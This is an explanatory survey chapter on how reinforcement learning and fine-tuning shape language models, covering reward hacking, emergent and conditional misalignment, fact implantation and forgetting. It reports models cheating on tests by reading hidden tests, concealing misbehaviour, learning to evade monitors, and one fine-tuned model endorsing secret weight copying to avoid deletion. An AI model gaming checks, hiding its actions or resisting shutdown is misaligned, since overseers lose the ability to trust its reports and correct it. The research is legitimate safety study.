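Developers can also stop partway, collect comparisons of the model's new answers and train a new proxy. Assuming that α and β stay the same in each round, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the distance d in k rounds adds βd ln k to the true reward. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing returns from retraining the reward model.

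### Rewards that a program can check

Scoring maths answers and code with a program avoids many of the problems with a reward model. A wrong number fails even if the explanation sounds confident, and the check is as strict after a million training steps as at the start. It also takes little enough compute to run on every attempt.

A check covers only what its author thought to test. If a test suite tries a sorting function on three lists, a model can pass by writing a function that stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one, but can't sort any other list. A model can also reach the correct answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning.

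In June 2026, this made it almost impossible for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to say how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

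| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. These were tests, not training, but an RL environment can score attempts the same way. If a trick gets past the checker, the attempt earns full reward, and training makes the trick more likely. Models can also exploit rewards that come from real users.

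Cheating rates vary widely between models on CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (the next most honest model), and 78% for xAI's Grok. So developers may well be able to reduce cheating, although these figures don't show how. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, warns that penalising cheating can backfire, because models in monitored RL environments may learn to evade the monitors.

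RL needs many attempts at the same task as well as a way to check the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at coding. A developer can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. But they can't send a thousand copies of the model through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them, and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of work. Patel also mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pre-training. Training a model to win a court case or build a business is harder still, because the result may take years to arrive and nobody can replay those years to find out which decision made the difference.

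### One score for thousands of steps

Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit for a result. It is hard even on a coding task that the model can attempt many times. As Sutskever told Patel, simple RL applies the final score to every step, and there may be thousands, so a model that succeeds despite a foolish detour learns to repeat the detour.

A model learns almost nothing from problems it almost never solves. GRPO, the algorithm Yang and colleagues used, has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail 98% of the time.

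A value function could help with both difficulties. It estimates the final reward the model can expect, given what it has done so far. The credit for a step is the change in that estimate. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of fixing a bug. It edits the wrong file, which lowers its chance to 20%. It notices and undoes the edit, and what it learned from the mistake raises its chance to 60%. Then it finds the bug and passes the tests, for a score of 1. If training uses only the final score, minus the average score of 0.5, all three steps get a credit of +0.5, including the wrong edit. With an accurate value function, they get −0.3, +0.4 and +0.4, so training discourages the mistake and encourages the recovery.

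Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and can tell that this was bad without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach after 1,000 steps could learn straight away not to start on it.

The disagreement is over whether a model can learn accurate estimates for long chains of reasoning. In the interview, Patel cited DeepSeek's paper on R1 for the view that this may be too hard, because there are so many possible paths and a wrong idea may later lead to a right one. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning" and expects developers to use value functions in future, if they don't already. PPO normally trains a value function alongside the language model, whereas GRPO doesn't use one.

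Even a perfect value function would not correct a bad reward, because it predicts whatever reward the developer has chosen. If a model usually passes after reading the hidden tests, the value estimate rises when it opens the test file, and that step gets the credit. Sutskever himself says that anything RL can do with a value function it can do without one, but more slowly.

### How far better graders can go

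Many of these failures look like faults in particular graders that engineers know how to fix, and there is good evidence for this view. Yang and colleagues reduced over-optimization by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion was rewarded every time. On science questions, when they ignored about half of the criteria, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a second, independent assessment to adjust how much weight each score gets in training. This raised the score given by an outside judge from 0.271 to 0.317. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. Gao's results suggest that larger reward models help too.

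But the researchers could tell these fixes worked because they had something better than the proxy to compare with, such as a stronger judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses known outcomes to develop rubrics for a judge, and reports that those outcomes keep the judge from rewarding fluent writing over success. Without a better judge or a known outcome, a developer can't easily tell whether its new grader is better or the model has become more convincing.

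Better scoring solves part of the honesty problem. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right then raises its expected score. If wrong answers instead lose 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A developer can therefore train a model to admit uncertainty on questions with known answers.

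But honesty matters most when the user can't check, such as when a model reports what it did during a long task, or why. A grader that compares the report with the record will catch some lies, but a model that conceals its actions well enough will still get full marks. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour, and says it could become more concerned if future models show much less of this, because they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how they will be graded, and cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

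Good judgement is difficult for a different reason. People can often recognise it, but only slowly and at great expense. In November 2026 METR published an update to its tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could use expert scores like these as a reward, but RL requires a score for every attempt, and Yang and colleagues found even a stronger AI judge too expensive for that. Experts may also not know for years whether a decision such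 as the choice of a research direction was good.

Patel says the large developers are betting that they can avoid this problem. They hope a model that practises on millions of checkable tasks will also become good at uncheckable ones. He considers this an open question. METR's results show that models are still weaker at judgement than at coding, but practice at coding could be improving their judgement too.

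## How training on a few examples changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. Practice at coding might improve a model's judgement, for example, but researchers have found harmful effects too. A few thousand examples of insecure code can lead a model to praise Nazis, and training on another model's chat answers can make a model worse at maths. Some newer models show much smaller effects, and developers can limit many of the side effects, but developers still can't reliably predict them.

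### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 500 cooking questions, each with a brief answer. The developer may want brief answers to everything, or only to questions about cooking. Both rules fit the examples equally well, but only the first calls for a brief answer to a question about tax. This is called underspecification, which means that many settings of the weights have the same training loss but behave differently on other inputs.

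A toy model with only two weights shows how training may choose between the rules. It gives a brief answer with this probability:

P(brief) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g + c·k)))

Here k is 1 for a cooking question and 0 for any other question. The weight g affects every question, and c affects only cooking questions. Both start at 0, so at first the model gives brief answers half of the time. In the training data k is always 1, so the loss depends only on the sum g + c. If training stops when the sum reaches 4, all of these settings fit equally well:

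| g | c | Brief answers about cooking | Brief answers about tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

Gradient descent, the usual training method, ends at the middle row because each step changes g and c by the same amount. The model then gives short answers about tax, although no example mentioned tax. If the developer adds tax questions and gives half of them long answers, g has to stay near 0, and only the bottom row still fits the examples.

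In a real model, pre-training has already produced many general features that fine-tuning can strengthen, such as a terse tone, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the examples. Pre-training has less of this ambiguity because its text includes both short and long passages on almost every subject.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis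 and gave dangerous medical advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the share of misaligned answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Because the second control used the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

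Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while models fine-tuned on correct ones did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

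The same broad change occurred in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning wears that training away. It also occurred when Wang and colleagues used RL to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Since scores alone were enough to cause the change, they suggest that it is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains something close to it.

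### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Their explanation begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to continue the speech of many kinds of characters, including criminals and people giving sarcastic advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice could teach the model each piece of bad advice separately, or it could strengthen a character, or persona, that gives bad advice. Strengthening the persona lowers the loss on all the examples at once, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

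To test this, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Some of the models trained with RL also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

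*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing a small group of persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the model before any fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment in that model through these directions.

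*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the persona features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the original human-written documents did not. So the format of the examples, or the way a model phrases them, must matter as well as their subject.

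Another explanation is based on the intention that the examples imply. An assistant seems malicious if it hides security flaws in a customer's program, but not if it supplies the same code for a class. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that apparent malice in the data moves the model away from its usual helpful persona. This fits well with Wang's account, since the implied intention could determine which persona training strengthens.

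Another possible explanation is that training itself favours a broad solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work that found the broad solution easier to reach, and more stable, than one confined to the training subject. They looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various schedules for changing the step size. No run had clearly better alignment at the same or lower training loss. Changing the schedule was therefore not enough to find a narrow solution, though one may still exist.

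In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) consider the question open. The explanations make competing predictions, but the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training settings.

### How much the effect varies

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that other researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment, using the same recipe each time. They tested the trained models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and misalignment hardly rose in these controls.

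For each behaviour, they calculated the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 10% to 55% gives a Δ of 0.5. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the results were:

| Model | Δ, all behaviours | Δ, deception | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
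| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Most of these models clearly show the effect, but its size varies enormously and has no obvious relationship with the number of weights. The two newest models changed least. The researchers suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because of how they trained it. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the main model fixed, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers the added weights were not applied to the part that combines information across tokens. It would therefore be premature to attribute the small change to better safety training.

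The models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning, so the deception figures make the increase look larger than it is. From a starting rate of 60%, a Δ of 0.425 means a rise to 77%. Ministral's high score may also be partly due to its loss of general ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

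After training on the original insecure-code dataset, these models scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions most studies use, but Δ for discrimination was 0.18 on the wider test. A developer using only the eight questions would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

Reward hacking gives a more realistic example. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment test but was more inclined to deceive and to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning can therefore have a troubling effect without making a model as overtly malicious as those in the best-known examples.

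### When harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples could make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows this in two models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Both complied with more harmful requests after training on school maths problems, film review sentiment classification, or code. Mixing harmful examples into the training data increased compliance further.

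*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews possible reasons why fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or its effects may depend on relatively few weights. If a refusal depends on the model starting with "I can't help", training it to start every answer with a calculation could remove the refusal, even if none of the training examples are about safety. Some researchers treat the loss of refusals as forgetting, like the loss of other skills learned earlier.

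Evidence from newer models is mixed. In the most reassuring result, Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers and found almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, including dangerous advice. But they made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, and a developer who uses more passes or a higher rate may see a larger increase.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, training separately on the lowest-rated and highest-rated answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the low-rated answers caused more. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps on ordinary human-written data. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe to train on just because it contains nothing harmful.

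### Teaching a model new facts

A model can generalize a new fact too widely or too narrowly. If a developer teaches a model that a company has a new chief executive, the model should use this when someone asks who signs the company's accounts, but it shouldn't name that person as the head of other companies.

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models became more likely to invent answers as they learned facts that were new to them. Underspecification is one possible explanation. Suppose the training data gives the birthplaces of 1,000 people who did not appear in the model's earlier training data. The examples fit both the rule "remember these birthplaces" and the rule "when asked about an unfamiliar person, name a plausible town".

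*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that false answers depended more on how unfamiliar the facts of one type were than on the share of new facts in the whole dataset. Learning unfamiliar facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, so the surrounding words had more influence on its answer. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training restored that attention and substantially reduced the false answers.

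*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* studies a related error called priming, in which a model applies a new fact where it doesn't belong. A model that learns about a village with blue bananas might start describing other fruit as blue. The study tested this with 1,320 varied texts on models from the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama families. The probability a model assigned to a text's key words before training predicted how much priming would follow.

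In the opposite failure, a model can repeat a fact but can't use it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* calls this the "Knowing–Using Gap". It proposes that fine-tuning can store a fact in layers where the calculations that need it can't reach it. Moving the stored representation to other layers by hand could restore the missing ability. A fixed rule for choosing the layers achieved 58 to 75% of the improvement that the best choices gave.

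Putting the fact in the model's input avoids this problem, because the model can relate it directly to the question. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from facts in context than from the same facts in fine-tuning data. This disadvantage of fine-tuning is not fixed. *From Style to Facts*, a large study with Google's Gemini 1.5, rejects a sharp division between teaching facts and teaching a task, and attributes fine-tuning's uneven results to specific features of the training.

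A 2026 report, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, tested whether one new fact could change a model's apparent values. The fact was that a fictional research consortium declares advanced language models to be moral persons in 2027. The report fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for three passes on 6,903 generated documents consistent with this fact, each about 1,000 tokens long. The method came from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which found that it often, but not always, implants what looks like a genuine belief.

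The author then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user because it was doing degrading work without pay. The fine-tuned model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the original model almost never did. But the original model sided with the AI in far more than 38% of its answers when its input included a summary of the invented fact. The fine-tuned model may have needed a cue to apply the fact, such as the year or the phrase "long-horizon" from the documents.

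The results were similar in longer conversations. In interviews about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and in one run endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. This went beyond the documents, where the finding was about 11 other models. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown, it behaved much like the original model. In a sixth, invented tool calls made the comparison unclear. The study used only one fact and at most five runs per model in each scenario, so it shows that such a change can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

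*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found that effects weaken with distance from the training subject. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed less on questions further from politics, but the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias. Training on false facts may do wider damage. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that this training made true and false statements less distinct in a model's activations.

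### Copying another model's answers

Developers sometimes use off-model SFT, which means fine-tuning one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* tested this by training several students on teachers' answers to Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests. Most students kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions. But some became much worse at maths, particularly at problems that need long reasoning, and removing the maths questions from Alpaca made no difference.

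Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so the harm doesn't come only from imitating a weaker teacher. The main cause wasn't that the text was hard for the student to predict, either. Lists of numbers written by the teacher were harder to predict than the teacher's chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm.

To test whether training had damaged the student's abilities in general, the researchers trained it on a mix of its own answers, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's, labelled "mode B". The trained model did worse at maths only when its instructions named mode B, so it had kept its original ability.

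The researchers tentatively conclude that the student adopts a style of reasoning that it can't use well. For example, RL had taught Qwen models to solve problems in their own style, which usually involves writing their working in mathematical notation. They stopped doing this after training on answers from Llama-8B, which rarely uses such notation in chat. Further training on a few of the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost performance, as did starting its solution with text from the original model.

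Together, these tests make a good case for the explanation, though none is conclusive by itself. The recovery is especially hard to explain if training had erased the ability, since a few chat answers can't teach advanced maths. Each benchmark had only 200 problems, so chance could move a score by three or four points, and small differences between students are weak evidence. Recovery was less complete when the researchers trained all the weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama model instead of using LoRA.

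The result also refines the usual advice to train on on-policy data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found that gains from maths training transferred better when the data was on-policy, with both RL and SFT. In the off-model study, students also trained on their own answers written in the voice of a pirate. These answers were off-policy, because the student doesn't normally write that way, but training on them hardly reduced its maths scores. It may therefore matter more that the training answers follow the model's own reasoning than that they use its usual wording.

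How much fine-tuning harms other abilities also depends on the training settings. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* shows that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce this harm while producing similar gains on the target task. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that performance on other subjects sometimes fell early in training, then recovered and improved. A developer who stopped training before the recovery would wrongly conclude that the data was harmful.

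### Useful generalization and ways to limit the harm

Fine-tuning would be almost useless if it changed only a model's answers to the training examples, because nobody can write an answer to every question. A developer who trains a model on a few thousand polite, accurate answers hopes it will be polite and accurate everywhere. Good behaviour can spread from a few examples, as bad behaviour does. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

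In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about such quick repairs. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. At least in this case, part of the apparent change in values was a response to answer length.

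The simplest way to limit harm is to mix in good examples, like the long tax answers in the toy model. Using 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment appear when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code had even a mild effect only when it made up 75% of the data. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing can also hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

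The underspecification has moved rather than disappeared. The harmless recipes rule out "be harmful everywhere", but the data still fits both "poison fish dishes" and "be harmful when the sea comes up". The researchers call this conditional misalignment, and found it after other repairs as well:

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue from training |
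|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was a note with the question saying that the answer was for a class. The last result shows that the teaching version was not always harmless, contrary to the original finding, although GPT-4o trained on the same data showed only 0.3% misalignment with the note. More encouragingly, later training on good data removed nearly all of the effect in the third row, even with the cue present.

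Developers can also reword the training instructions. In inoculation prompting, they add a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example and leave it out when people use the model. The line already makes bad answers more likely, so training doesn't have to change the model's general character as much. *Inoculation Prompting* found that this reduced emergent misalignment while the model still learned to write insecure code.

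Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment in such models could still be triggered both by the original line and by harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction to do so. When they later repeated the instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. These methods clearly reduce harm, and the researchers still consider them useful, but a model that answers ordinary questions well may still give misaligned answers to other prompts.

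### What developers can predict before training

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a proposal to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning by measuring how strongly the training data aligns with persona directions in the model's activations. This might catch data that looks harmless to a person. In earlier work that the paper builds on, training on maths problems with invalid solutions moved a model towards an "evil" persona.

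Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning. Their prediction used the model's activations on those questions before fine-tuning, and it explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores. A developer could use it to choose which questions to test more heavily, but would have to fine-tune a model first, because the prediction is fitted to scores from fine-tuned models.

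Checks during training can also help. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But the developer has to know which feature to watch, and Wang's team found this one by studying models that were already misaligned.

Nobody has shown how to predict all the changes that a new combination of model and data will produce. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the usual eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the Δ for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Even repeating the same training can give a different result. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that hinted at Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about role-play. They excluded one copy that failed to suppress the persona. They then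 told the other nine "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked their names. Some never answered "Hitler", while others did so up to 90% of the time.

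## Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

Fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new data, or by training the model on answers it writes itself. These methods require more computation than plain supervised fine-tuning, and language models still forget a little. Separately, a network can become worse at learning. Very long pre-training also seems to make some small models easier to damage.

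### Two weights and two tasks

Forgetting occurs even in a model with two weights. Let its output be:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the target is 1. The weights (1, 0) give the correct output. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the target is 0, but with these weights the output is 1.

Suppose a developer then trains the model on B alone. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Both of B's inputs are 1, so both weights fall by the same amount until they add up to 0, and training ends at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

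The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) fit both. But the weights where training stopped also have zero loss on B, so training on B did not push the model toward (1, −1). Those weights were closer to the starting point, at a distance of 0.71 instead of 1.

If the developer trains on both examples together, with a step size of one half, the first step again moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5). B's error is now zero but A's output is too low, so the next step raises w₁ to 0.75. This makes B's output slightly too high, so the following step lowers w₂. The weights settle only at (1, −1), the only point where both errors are zero. Training on old examples along with new ones is called replay.

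### From sums to language models

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two, and it forgot the first set while learning the second. They called this catastrophic interference. Pre-training mostly avoids it because developers shuffle the text, so the model keeps returning to every subject. Soon after training on a page of chemistry, it will see more history and more code.

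Fine-tuning a model on one subject brings back the problem of forgetting. According to work cited in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), larger models and more pre-training data make forgetting less severe but don't prevent it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), SFT on chemistry questions raised the chemistry accuracy of a Qwen model with seven billion weights from 32% to 66%. But the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 74% to 35%. Its general knowledge score fell much less, from 72% to 65%, and its score on a test of common sense rose by about three points.

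A model can score lower after training without having lost the ability. The models that got worse at maths after off-model SFT, for example, seemed to have stopped using a skill they still had. Until somebody finds retraining that gets the model to use the skill again, users see the same drop in performance as if it had been erased.

### Replay and penalties

Replay is the simplest remedy, but it requires the old data. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model usually doesn't have the text or the RL environments its maker used. Replay also takes more computation. If half of every batch is old material, the model needs twice as many batches to see the same new examples. Replay directly protects only the abilities that the old examples exercise. In the toy model, a third task would be safe only if its example were also replayed or happened to agree with (1, −1).

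Some researchers have a model generate the old examples instead of storing them. In a related method called re-invocation, the developer first does ordinary SFT, then has the model answer general prompts and trains it to match the original model's probabilities on those answers. In the chemistry experiment, the average score on six tests of earlier abilities fell from 65.5% to 53.4% after SFT. Re-invocation raised it to 60.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss, with almost no decline in chemistry performance.

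The other classic remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered for the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed the best-known version, Elastic Weight Consolidation, in 2017. The model trains on task B with this loss:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on B, and wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much A's outputs depend on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy model, A's input to w₂ is 0, so A's outputs don't depend on w₂, and F is (1, 0). For any λ above 0, training then leaves w₁ at 1 and lowers w₂ to −1.

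The result is worse if the importance estimates are wrong. With F = (1, 1) and λ = 1, training ends at about (0.67, −0.33). The output on A is 0.67 instead of 1, and on B it is 0.33 instead of 0, so the model has partly forgotten one task and only partly learned the other. The method also stores an old value and an importance for every weight, which adds 14 billion numbers for a model with seven billion weights. The developer needs some of the old data to estimate the importances, but not during the new training.

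A large model uses most of its weights for many things at once, so each weight's importance is also hard to estimate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that in a small network, how far the weights had moved, with important weights counting for more, explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. The change in the network's outputs predicted forgetting much better.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

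Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools, using either SFT or RL. RL used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL kept much more of the model's earlier ability. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in performance on other tasks. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

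They attribute this to how far each method moves the model's outputs. Suppose a network sees a handwritten 4 and any even digit counts as a right answer. It starts with a 50% probability on "4", 10% on "2" and 40% on "9". RL samples the network's own answers and reinforces the right ones. If it keeps the two right answers in their original proportions, the network ends at 83% "4" and 17% "2". The KL divergence from the starting probabilities, KL(new‖old), is log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, the smallest possible for a network that is always right.

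The solution SFT reaches depends on the labels. If the labels happen to use "2" for every even digit, the network learns to answer "2" for even digits with 100% probability. This is just as accurate, but the divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The "razor" in the paper's title refers to this result.

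They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify digits as odd or even and to recognise pictures of clothes. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot the clothes. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the digit task, the SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. A quadratic in the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while no measure of change in the weights or activations explained more than 58%. In the toy model too, the weights (0.5, −0.5) moved less than (1, −1) but led to more forgetting.

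A developer can measure this divergence during fine-tuning, without having to test every old ability. (The best predictor was KL(old‖new), while the proof concerns KL(new‖old). The latter explained 93% of the variation, so this gap between theory and experiment is small.)

Two further experiments on the digits suggest that the protection doesn't come from RL itself. In one, the researchers worked out the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least possible divergence, and a model trained on these with SFT forgot even less than one trained with RL. In the other, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network did as well as RL.

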